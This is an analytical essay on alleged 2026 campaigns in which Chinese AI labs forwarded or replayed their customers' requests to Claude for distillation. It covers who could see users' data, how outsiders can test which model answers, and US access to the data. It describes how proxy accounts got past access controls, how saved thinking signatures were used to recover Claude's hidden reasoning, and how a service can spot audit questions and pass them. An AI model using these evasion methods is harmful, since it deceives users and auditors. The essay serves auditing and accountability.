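Suppose an engineer asks Kimi why a program can't connect to its database, and attaches the program's settings file. The request travels to Moonshot over an encrypted connection, so the engineer's internet provider can see where it is going but cannot read it. Moonshot decrypts the request, as any model provider must, and can then read the question and the file. It also knows which account sent them and from what internet address.

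Normally, Moonshot's server would pass the text to a Kimi model. To forward the request, the server would send it to the proxy service instead, probably after replacing the Kimi model's name with a Claude model's. The engineer would be unlikely to notice a delay. Xie and colleagues built a relay and found that it added about six milliseconds. A detour abroad would add more, but a model often takes several seconds to answer anyway. Anthropic does not say how Moonshot chose which requests to forward.

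The proxy service attaches the key of one of its own accounts and forwards the request. Xie and colleagues point out that a relay has to end one encrypted connection and open another, so the whole text is readable on its machines in between. The operator could copy the engineer's file, including any passwords in it, before Anthropic received anything. If the proxy reaches Claude through a cloud platform, a fourth company handles the text too.

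When the request reaches Anthropic, it appears to come from the proxy's account. Anthropic says most of the accounts in the Moonshot case seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. The metadata would not include the engineer's name, Kimi account or internet address unless Moonshot had passed them along.

The text of a request could still help identify the user after the metadata is removed. A settings file may name the company and its servers, and a file path often includes the programmer's user name. Anthropic presumably relied on the content when it judged that the Chengdu user was likely affiliated with the PLA, because the account details would have led to the proxy service.

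Claude's answer returns by the same route, and Moonshot shows it to the engineer as Kimi's. Xie and colleagues note that a program at the user's end cannot detect whether a relay has replaced the provider's answer, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect anything without testing for it. Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training, and that both Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. By then, the engineer's settings file could be in the records of Moonshot, the proxy service and Anthropic, although the engineer had agreed to deal only with Moonshot.

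### The market for accounts

Proxy services are easy to find in China. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude.

Besides stolen credit cards, the services use loopholes to keep their prices low. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists free API credits, unused quotas, educational and corporate discounts, and shared subscriptions.

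The article also describes a common trick in which a proxy's customer selects an expensive model and the proxy sends the request to a cheaper, worse one. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly gave users Claude when they had asked for a model that was usually cheaper. Users have little reason to complain about getting a better model than they were promised, whereas they may notice the poor answers from a worse one.

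### Why coding harnesses send so much

Unlike Moonshot, DeepSeek allegedly chose which users' requests to forward based on the software they used. Anthropic says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified a coding harness, a program that lets a model work on a user's files. It then allegedly tagged the users of these programs and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic does not say how DeepSeek chose among the tagged users.

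The harnesses included OpenCode and two of Anthropic's own products, Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK. A programmer can often connect a harness to another company's model just by changing the address it sends requests to. Some people allegedly set an Anthropic program to use DeepSeek but received answers from Claude.

A harness sends the model far more than the user types. Suppose a programmer types "fix the login test". The harness adds its standing instructions and a list of actions the model may request, such as opening a file or running a command. The model has no direct access to the programmer's disk, so it requests the login code, and the harness opens the file and sends the contents. The model then requests a run of the test. The harness runs it and sends back the error message, which might include the address and password of a database. After twenty such rounds, the model may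 have received a dozen files and several pages of error messages.

The harness also sends the same material repeatedly, because a model generally keeps no memory between requests. Each request includes the earlier conversation unless the harness trims or summarises it. A file first sent in the second of twenty rounds could reach the provider nineteen times.

Credentials easily get into these requests because programmers often keep them in settings files near the code. Internal documents get in when someone points a harness at a folder and asks for a summary. The user may never open the files the harness sends and may not know that one contains a password. This helps explain why the DeepSeek examples include live credentials and a company's internal plans. If DeepSeek selected harness users, as Anthropic alleges, it selected the customers whose requests were likely to reveal the most.

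*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that the answers sent back to a coding harness can include file changes and commands for the user's computer. The harness may run these commands with the programmer's permissions. If the allegation is true, Claude was writing commands for the computers of people who thought DeepSeek's model was writing them. Any relay along the way could also have altered the commands, and the paper cites earlier research that found malicious relays in actual use. Anthropic does not allege that any relay altered an answer in the Moonshot or DeepSeek cases.

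### Replay and purchased logs

Forwarding is one of the ways Chinese developers allegedly obtained Claude's answers to real people's questions. The other methods expose users' data to different companies.

| Company | Method | Which model users thought they were using | Which model answered them | Who gained access to their data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | live forwarding | Kimi | Claude | the proxy service and Anthropic |
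| DeepSeek | live forwarding for selected users of coding harnesses | DeepSeek | Claude | the proxy service and Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | replay | MiMo | MiMo | the proxy services and Anthropic, at a later date |
| SenseTime | purchase of saved exchanges | Claude, or an application that used it | Claude | the sellers and SenseTime |

Many of the sessions that Xiaomi replayed came from coding harnesses, according to Anthropic, so they could contain the same kinds of files as DeepSeek's forwarded requests. Users could not have detected the replaying by testing the service, because MiMo wrote the answers and Xiaomi sent the data out only afterwards.

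In a live session, the harness can run Claude's code on the user's computer and report whether it works. In a replay, the developer has only the transcript, so it can't test the code in the user's project. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to reconstruct users' working environments from the transcripts, perhaps for this reason.

SenseTime's purchases moved data in the opposite direction, to a Chinese company. The transcripts came from applications or routing services that logged users' exchanges with Claude and sold them. Anthropic already had the data because Claude had answered the original questions. A Chinese regulator worried about data going to the United States would therefore find little to object to in the purchases themselves, although many of the original users may have been in China and may have sent Claude sensitive material.

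Anthropic says MiniMax did without a seller by setting up its own proxy service, through a shell company that does not disclose its connection to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax did this to collect its customers' exchanges for training. The conclusion is reasonable, because a Chinese developer that only wanted to earn money as a reseller would probably have offered its own models too. But Anthropic infers the purpose from how the service is set up, and does not report seeing the exchanges in MiniMax's training data.

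Anthropic says some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A single proxy operator could therefore have had access to data from several companies.

### How much traffic was there?

Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests in ten days average about 30,000 a day. Across 5,380 accounts, that is under six per account, fewer than many people send to a chatbot in a day.

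Most of the other campaigns in Anthropic's report sent far more exchanges per account each day. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 each. Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, about 280 per account per day. Xiaomi's average was about 13, closer to Moonshot's.

Light use makes an account harder to distinguish from a normal customer's. It also fits the period, since Anthropic was stepping up its efforts to detect Chinese users by early July (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). But the average may be misleading because it assumes that all 5,380 accounts were active for the full ten days, while proxy services continually replace accounts that Anthropic bans. If each account had lasted only two days, each would have averaged about 28 requests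 a day. Other customers of the proxy service may also have used these accounts, which would make each account's total traffic higher.

The number of people affected is even less certain. If every request came from a different person, Moonshot exposed almost 300,000 customers in those ten days. If the requests came from coding harnesses and each task took 30 requests, the total would be about 10,000 tasks. One programmer can easily complete several tasks a day, so the number of customers could be in the low thousands. Anthropic does not say which kind of software Moonshot's customers used.

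Anthropic's larger totals do not separate forwarded requests from other traffic. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July average about 250,000 a day. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July average about 864,000 a day, roughly three and a half times Moonshot's rate.

Anthropic counted over 3 million exchanges from Zhipu in ten days and says most of them served to clean up material the company had already extracted from Claude. Much of DeepSeek's traffic could also be cleanup of this kind rather than customer requests, so the 12.1 million figure does not establish that DeepSeek forwarded more customer requests than Moonshot.

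The figures also do not show how much Kimi's service relied on Claude. 林 points out that this depends partly on what share of Kimi's total traffic was forwarded. Anthropic does not know that total, and Moonshot has not supplied it. For a model with users around the world, 30,000 requests a day may well be a small fraction.

### What could the companies gain?

Anthropic says that laboratories rerouted their users' requests to Claude to collect the exchanges for training, and it states no other motive. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the results to improve their own models.

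Real requests cover what customers want, including the muddled instructions and badly organised projects that an engineer inventing practice questions might not think of. A long coding session also shows whether an answer worked, because the harness reports each test result and the user often asks for corrections. A developer could use that feedback to select the best examples. Anthropic does not describe these advantages, but they would explain why DeepSeek concentrated on users of coding harnesses.

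Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use. Anthropic's evidence is that most of the replay began just as the extended trial was ending. This timing fits the theory, but companies often run free trials simply to win customers, and Xiaomi could have decided to use the sessions only after collecting them.

The need for training data does not fully explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek showed Claude's answers to their users. A company can collect the same questions, answer them with its own model and send copies to Claude later, as Xiaomi allegedly did. Live forwarding lets the company see how the user reacts to Claude's answer and test that answer in a working project, but it is more likely to be discovered. The two companies may therefore have had other motives, although Anthropic does not state any.

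The companies may have wanted to give some customers better answers. Users who received Claude's work would have credited Kimi or DeepSeek with it, and a company might especially want to impress programmers, who can switch models easily. This motive would have been stronger before Moonshot released K3. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, the programmer Bochinski (2026) describes using K3 alongside Claude in July and being unable to tell them apart for practical purposes. That is one person's impression, and it assumes that Kimi, not Claude, wrote K3's answers.

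Moonshot may also have lacked the computing power to answer every request itself. On 19 July it suspended new K3 subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Sending some requests to Claude would have reduced the load, and many companies use relays to switch to another model when their usual one is overloaded. But Anthropic does not give dates for the ten days in which it counted the forwarded requests, so the forwarding may have been unrelated to the shortage. Moonshot also turned away new subscribers, which suggests that it could not, or did not want to, send all its excess demand to Claude.

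A shortage of computing power would only partly explain why DeepSeek would choose harness users. Their long requests take a lot of computing power, so forwarding them would free more capacity than forwarding short chat questions. But a company that only wanted to handle overflow could forward heavy requests without checking which program had sent them, so the checks that Anthropic describes fit the training motive better.

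Forwarding would also have cost money. Bochinski gives K3's price as $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens in its answers, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude's top model. At those prices, a request of 100,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 would bring Moonshot $0.33 and cost $1.10 to forward. The real loss was probably smaller, because most of the forwarded requests went to Opus, which is not Anthropic's top model, and proxy services often sell access at a discount. With a large enough discount, Moonshot might have made a profit. But if it did lose money on each request, a wish to collect training data or satisfy customers would explain the forwarding better than a wish to save on computing.

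Neither company has offered its own explanation. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林.

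## How strong is the evidence, and who could check it?

Moonshot and DeepSeek have not commented, so the public case that they forwarded requests depends on records that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic is in a good position to know what reached its servers, but has more difficulty knowing who sent it because the requests came through a proxy service.

### What Anthropic has and has not published

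Anthropic writes that it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" to specific Chinese companies. It does not define the phrase, which intelligence analysts normally use for a well-supported judgement that could still be wrong. As evidence, it gives the number of accounts and requests, the countries where Moonshot's accounts seemed to be, an outline of each company's methods, and the examples of exposed data. It has not published any logs or even a redacted request, and it does not explain what connected the forwarded traffic to Moonshot or DeepSeek, or what its judgement about the PLA user is based on. Shen reported that experts had already faulted the July accusation about Kimi K3 for its lack of evidence, so Anthropic had good reason to publish more.

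Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and app package names for a network of fake dating apps. Other companies can use these details to look for the same operators. Anthropic gives no such list for the distillation campaigns. Publishing one might have helped proxy services hide better, but without it other companies cannot compare the accounts with their own records.

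In February, Anthropic said it had compared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had confirmed seeing the same behaviour on their own platforms. It may have used these methods again. But the metadata in February led to the accused companies' own staff. A forwarded request starts with a customer, so much of the information in it is about the customer rather than the company that forwarded it.

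Some claims in the September report must rest on more than the text customers wrote. Anthropic says DeepSeek tagged harness users, which would have happened on DeepSeek's servers before anything reached Claude. DeepSeek may have left the tags in the requests. Its engineers may also have asked Claude to help write the forwarding software, as SenseTime allegedly did with its distillation software. In that case Anthropic could have read the code, and its evidence would be much stronger than its report shows. Or Anthropic may have noticed that the forwarded requests all came from harnesses and guessed the rest.

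The claim about hidden reasoning is easier to assess. Claude often works through a problem before answering, and Anthropic withholds the full text of this reasoning to make distillation harder. The API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's system uses to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic issues the signatures, so it should be able to recognise one that comes back in the wrong session and trace it to the original exchange. That would be good evidence that someone saved the exchanges and extracted the reasoning, though a signature alone would not be enough to identify them.

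On 30 September, OpenAI described a similar campaign from July and said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of it, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model decrypt it in another. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which makes the technique credible. But OpenAI competes with Moonshot, gave no technical evidence that Moonshot was responsible, and was unsure whether all the activity was related. Its account gives some support to the claim that Moonshot extracted reasoning from American models, but it does not mention forwarding customers' requests.

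### Could something else explain the traffic?

Anthropic might have confused replayed conversations with live ones, because the two can look much alike. It was evidently aware of the difference, though, because it says it found no indication that Xiaomi had used Claude's answers to serve its users.

Anthropic could check this when a conversation continues, because the next request normally repeats the earlier answers. If Claude is answering live, those answers should match what Anthropic sent. In a replayed Kimi session, they would be Kimi's. Anthropic does not say whether it made this comparison. The check can't be used on a single question with no follow-up. A match also wouldn't show that the user was a person, because a developer can have a program play the user. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude write both sides of some conversations.

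Some users might have set their harness to Claude themselves. Users with the wrong settings are an unlikely source of Moonshot's almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and they would not have saved the answers to train Kimi. This explanation is harder to rule out for DeepSeek. Claude Code sends almost the same text whether a programmer connects it to DeepSeek or to Claude, because it adds much the same standing instructions. Anthropic would need some trace of DeepSeek's own system, such as the tags, to tell the two kinds of request apart. Its claim about tagging is therefore important, but it spends only two sentences on it.

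Shared accounts are another possible source of error. Some of Alibaba's accounts allegedly carried other companies' requests. The accounts in the Moonshot case could also have been used by people with no connection to Moonshot, including some who had knowingly bought access to Claude.

Anthropic can apparently separate customers who share an account. In a case about poxvirus research, it found that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account, and it identified about an hour of work by one of them. Assigning a few requests to the wrong customer would barely change a total of 300,000, but the Chengdu example depends on assigning one user correctly. If that user was another customer of the proxy service, Moonshot did not leak the data.

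A dishonest reseller might also have sold Claude under Kimi's name without Moonshot's involvement. Resellers do mislabel models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three unofficial resellers with the official services and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the real one. Resellers usually substitute a cheaper model, but a reseller with stolen accounts may pay very little for Claude.

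The strongest detail in Anthropic's account against the reseller theory is that Moonshot allegedly saved forwarded exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models. A reseller has no model to train, but it could have sold the exchanges to Moonshot, just as data vendors allegedly sold exchanges to SenseTime. That would explain most of what Anthropic describes without Moonshot forwarding anything. To rule this out, Anthropic would need evidence that the requests passed through Moonshot's servers, such as network addresses or internal labels. It may well have such evidence, but it has not said so. The reseller theory is therefore the hardest to rule out using the published account.

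### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic has several reasons to want people to believe the accusation. A customer who thinks that Kimi leaks data, or that Claude wrote some of Kimi's best answers, has a reason to pay for Claude instead. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation may let competitors charge less. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and in February it cited distillation as a reason for them.

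But a false claim would have been risky, because Moonshot and DeepSeek could have used their own records to discredit Anthropic. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares, so it had a strong incentive to clear its name. Anthropic also depends on businesses trusting it with confidential requests, and a fabricated story about other companies' customers would have damaged that trust.

The accusation is also somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its controls and that it received and examined sensitive data from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

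Anthropic also included details that weaken its case, which someone inventing a story would have had little reason to do. It wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers, and it accused Xiaomi only of replay. Anthropic's interests are more likely to have affected which examples it chose and how firmly it worded them than to have led it to invent the traffic. The PLA judgement deserves particular caution because it made the story much more newsworthy and readers cannot assess it.

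### What the companies have said

Neither company appears to have publicly denied forwarding requests. They gave Bloomberg no comment when the report came out and were still silent when the Chinese investigation became public on 22 September, according to Stan. Eight days later, Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, and the article appeared without a reply.

This silence is weak evidence that the claim is true. A completely false claim would be easy to deny, and a Moonshot employee was quick to mock the accusation about K3 in July. But a company under investigation has to consider how the regulator will read anything it publishes, and Moonshot also has to consider future investors. A denial that was only partly true would be dangerous, because the regulator could check it against the company's records. Lawyers would probably advise saying nothing whether or not the claim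 is true.

### How outsiders can test which model answers

An outsider can test an AI service without Anthropic's records. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it, but the answer is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, the name of Meta's model, and they usually did. A company forwarding requests to Claude could tell it to call itself Kimi in the same way. Conversely, a Kimi model trained on Claude's answers might call itself Claude even if no requests were forwarded.

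A better test is to ask a service the same questions many times and compare how often it gives each answer with how often a model whose identity is certain does. A model may answer the same question differently each time, but it gives some answers more often than others. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, one model might choose 7 in 60% of its answers and another in 20%. An auditor could run this test.

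Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a formal test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. They had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and counted how often two continuations had the same text in the same position. If the service's answers resemble the reference model's less than the answers within each set resemble one another, the service is probably running something different.

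In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. It detected every swap between two different models, except some within Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the versions Meta published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

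A service can fail the test without having swapped the model, because compression or different software settings can also change its answers. Some of the Llama services differed from Meta's versions as much as a completely different model would. To show that suspicious answers came from Claude, an auditor would also have to compare them with Claude's.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the test cheaper by using five simple questions, such as choosing a number, a letter or a colour, and asking each one 50 times. The study covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but no Kimi model, and tested all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a different model that actually answered. For four models examined in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

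All these tests need a trustworthy reference. Miao and colleagues took their DeepSeek reference from DeepSeek's own service, which is reasonable when the suspect is a reseller. But Anthropic accuses the developer itself, and if DeepSeek had forwarded some of the reference requests to Claude, the reference would have contained Claude's answers.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have solved this problem by publishing their models' weights, which let an auditor run a copy on separate computers and be certain that no request goes to Claude. This isn't possible with a closed model, because the auditor can test only the developer's own service. Running a copy can be expensive, though. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A cloud company or a well-funded university could manage that, but most customers could not.

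Even with the weights, an auditor can't rely on finding identical answers. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most likely word at every step, sent 100 questions to their own copies and to commercial services, and never got an exact match. Small differences in hardware and software probably changed the wording.

They found log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, more informative. These scores can differ even between two versions of the same model. In March 2025 DeepSeek's API could return the scores of the top 20 candidates, while Anthropic's returned none. DeepSeek therefore could not have obtained genuine scores from Claude, but it could have answered requests for them itself.

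The most robust method that Cai and colleagues considered requires the company's cooperation. A protected area of the processor certifies which model is running, and with suitable settings it can also keep the user's data private. In their trial with a small model, this reduced the system's output by less than 3% when it handled many requests at once.

### Why a clean result proves little

The tests work best when a service replaces the model for every request, which Anthropic does not allege. Suppose a company forwards 1% of its requests at random and an auditor sends it 300. The chance that none of the 300 is forwarded is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the company forwards a smaller share, the auditor needs to send more requests to have the same chance that at least one is forwarded.

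| Share of requests forwarded at random | Requests needed for a 95% chance that at least one is forwarded |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor also has to recognise the forwarded answers. If a service forwarded 1% of requests, 300 requests would produce three answers from Claude on average, and nothing would mark them. Suppose Kimi chooses the number 7 in 60% of its answers and Claude in 20%. The service would then choose 7 in 59.6% of its answers, and an auditor would need roughly 60,000 answers to distinguish that from 60%. A question that Claude answers in a way Kimi never does would work much better, if the auditor could find one.

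When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Claude and Kimi should be easier to tell apart than two versions of one model, but a share of 1% would be much harder to detect than a fifth.

Anthropic could help an auditor check whether Moonshot forwards requests to Claude. The auditor could put a different secret, random phrase in each request to Moonshot's own service, then ask Anthropic which phrases it had received. Anthropic could not guess them, so a correct phrase would show that the request had reached it. Sending the requests directly to Moonshot would also rule out the possibility that a dishonest reseller had forwarded them.

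None of this helps much if the company chooses which requests to forward. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only selected harness users' requests, so an auditor who sent ordinary chat questions would find nothing, even after sending 300,000. Even with a harness, an auditor with one account would have a 99% chance of finding nothing if DeepSeek selected 1% of harness users and forwarded everything they sent, however many requests the auditor made. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor would need about 300 accounts that all looked like those of real programmers.

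A company could also recognise the test itself. Cai and colleagues describe services that look for known test questions, answer those with the genuine model and use a substitute for everything else. DeepSeek's alleged method of checking requests for certain text could do this too. Five questions about numbers and colours, repeated 50 times each, would be easy to spot. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a service could treat test requests differently, but their method of estimating the substituted share assumes that it does not. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) cites research on how a service can fake a model's characteristic answers.

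A test in December that found no forwarding also wouldn't show whether the companies forwarded data in July. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity by August, and a company under investigation would probably have stopped forwarding anyway.

Old conversations may therefore be more useful than new tests. Harnesses can keep transcripts on the user's computer, so some programmers probably still have answers they received from Kimi or DeepSeek in the summer. A researcher with the published weights could calculate how likely the model was to write each answer. Writing style may also help, since Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which software could tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy. The software might do worse with a Kimi model that had learned from Claude, and a few odd answers would prove little. But old transcripts avoid the problem of selective forwarding,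 because the company could not have known that anyone would later test them.

Transcripts could show that Kimi probably did not write an answer, but not how many customers' requests Moonshot forwarded or what data it sent. To find that out, investigators would need the service's design and processing records. 林 also considers such records necessary to confirm where an online service's answers come from. Moonshot and DeepSeek hold those records, and the Chinese regulator is the outsider most likely to see them.

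## What could Anthropic or the US government do with the data?

Anthropic may also have records of the forwarded requests. What happened to the requests after they arrived depends on Anthropic's rules and on what US agencies could persuade or compel it to hand over.

### How long Anthropic keeps a request

Anthropic normally deletes API requests and Claude's answers within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The exceptions for misuse are more relevant here.

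| Material | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| ordinary API requests and answers | up to 30 days |
| requests and answers that its automated safety checks flag as violating its usage policy | up to 2 years |
| the scores those checks produce | up to 7 years |
| anything it needs in order to enforce the policy or comply with the law | no fixed limit |

Under the 30-day rule, the last of Moonshot's exchanges from May to July 2026 should have been gone by the end of August, before Anthropic published its report. Anthropic could keep flagged requests until the summer of 2028. It had grounds to keep the Chengdu data because it was treating the traffic as abuse, but it has not said whether it still has the data.

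These periods apply to commercial accounts. Anthropic does not say what kind of accounts the proxy services used, but at least some were probably API accounts, because Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved thinking signatures, which the API returns.

Anthropic may have kept little or nothing from other forwarded requests. Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic stores nothing after it returns the answer, except to combat misuse or comply with the law (Anthropic's *API and data retention*). In an unrelated case about virus research, Anthropic found that a Claude reseller had used zero data retention to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also give it no access to what customers send through Amazon's or Google's cloud, except for certain advanced models. If a proxy service used those clouds, Amazon or Google would hold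 any remaining copies, and a US agency would have to ask them for the data.

### Who may read it, and may Anthropic train on it?

By default, no Anthropic employee can read customers' stored conversations with its Mythos-class models, the company's most capable. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated check flags possible harm, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026)). But most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. Anthropic may protect Opus data in the same way, though these rules do not require it to.

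Anthropic does not train its models on what commercial customers submit unless they send it as feedback or agree to its use, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Its commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, similarly bar such training. However, Anthropic's separate notice on its training sources lists users' requests "flagged for violating our Usage Policy", which may refer only to consumer accounts. The consumer privacy policy lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training.

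Anthropic says it used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards, so it may well have used forwarded requests to improve its detection of distillation. This use would be fairly harmless, because a detection program produces a score and is unlikely to repeat anyone's password. A language model trained on the same text might repeat one, but there is no sign that Anthropic trained Claude on the forwarded data.

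Anthropic makes all these promises to its customer, which in this case was a fraudulent account. The engineer whose code reached Claude had no agreement with Anthropic, and could not have asked for the code to be deleted without knowing that Anthropic had it.

### What Anthropic's staff did with it

Anthropic's description of the Chengdu case shows that its staff examined at least some of the forwarded material. Anthropic does not say how many people saw the data or whether they used Claude to search it first.

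The same report also suggests that Anthropic deliberately looks for this kind of material. Its biology team searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic writes that researchers accidentally disclose secrets of defensive value, and that AI companies will gain a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It hopes this early insight can help governments act. Anthropic was writing about biological threats, not surveillance cameras, but it could search forwarded Kimi requests in much the same way.

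Anthropic also says that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not say which authorities, or whether it considered sharing appropriate in the Moonshot case. "Intelligence" could mean the addresses of fraudulent accounts, a summary of Moonshot's methods or the Chengdu data itself. Anthropic says it gave its findings in the virus case to government authorities, but it makes no such statement about the Chengdu user.

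### How US agencies could obtain it

The simplest way for the US government to get the data would be for Anthropic to offer it. Anthropic's policy on government requests would not prevent this, because it covers only data that agencies ask for. Under that policy, Anthropic gives agencies customers' data only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

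Anthropic's consumer privacy policy that took effect in July, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, lets the company volunteer data to authorities when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with fraud or enforce its terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the July changes do not apply to API customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, treated those customers' content as confidential and allowed disclosure to outsiders only where the law required it.

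The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies may reveal about their customers' messages, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that these companies can be sued for improper disclosure. But the Act lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, and Anthropic could argue that this exception covers evidence of fraud against it. It is less clear how the Act applies to a conversation with an AI model than to an email.

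An agency that wanted more data than Anthropic offered could seek a court order. If the proxy service had paid with stolen cards, for example, investigators could seek a search warrant for its accounts, and the data they received might include customers' requests unrelated to the theft. They would have to act before the data was deleted under the 30-day rule, but they could ask Anthropic to preserve it for 90 days while they obtained the warrant.

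Such demands have been rare. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It also received 20 requests for other information, such as names and email addresses, and provided data in seven cases. The newest report listed on its transparency page in July covers those six months (Anthropic, 2026), so the public does not yet know whether any agency asked about the forwarded traffic.

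Anthropic promises to notify affected users of government requests unless it believes the law forbids notice or there is an emergency. Here, any notice would go to the proxy operator's account, and the person in Chengdu would not receive it.

### Foreign-intelligence surveillance

US intelligence agencies have broader powers over foreigners abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they can direct American communications companies to hand over the messages of non-Americans they reasonably believe are outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but not each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community.

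Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, in the middle of the period when Moonshot was allegedly sending data to Claude, but collection continued. The court had approved new procedures on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, explains that these procedures and the orders to companies that depend on them remain valid for the full year. Yahoo refused to obey such an order during a similar lapse in 2008 and lost in court.

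A person in Chengdu with likely PLA ties is an obvious target for this kind of surveillance, but forwarding makes that person hard to find. The agencies select targets by identifiers such as an email address or phone number, and Anthropic would normally have had only those of the proxy's account, not the Chengdu user's. An agency could target the proxy's account if it knew which one to name, and Anthropic's investigators could have told it. A small voluntary disclosure could therefore allow the agency to compel Anthropic to hand over much more.

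Congress has not settled what happens to Section 702 after March. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill, but on 18 November it was still uncertain whether the bill would include the renewal. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewing it before the new Congress arrives unless the renewal includes major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). They mainly want agencies to need a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' data, which would not protect Kimi's users in China.

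If Congress does not renew the law, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the account. The PLA would probably qualify as part of a foreign power, but agencies would find it harder to show that the PLA was using an account registered in Singapore under a false name.

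Outsiders are unlikely to learn whether any of this happened. Once a year, Anthropic reports how many national-security demands it received, but only as a range and after a one-year delay. For 2024, the range was 0 to 99. On that schedule, the figure for 2026 will not appear before 2028, and another range starting at zero would not show whether Anthropic had received any demands.

### How serious was the exposure?

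The live credentials for several large Chinese companies and a Russian government database are the most serious part of the data, because someone could have used them before the owners knew anything was wrong. The other material would be useful mainly as information about Chinese surveillance and industry.

The Chinese government also cannot verify what Anthropic did with the data. A denial from Anthropic would not settle the matter, because US secrecy rules can prevent a company from revealing a national-security order. A cautious Chinese official would have to assume that US intelligence had everything Anthropic received. Anthropic gives a similar reason for barring Chinese companies from Claude.

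But the US government can't rely on Anthropic to act on its behalf. In June, Anthropic was in court over the government's decision to label it a national-security threat, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). That dispute makes secret, informal cooperation somewhat less likely, though the two sides agree about Chinese distillation and have good reason to work together on it.

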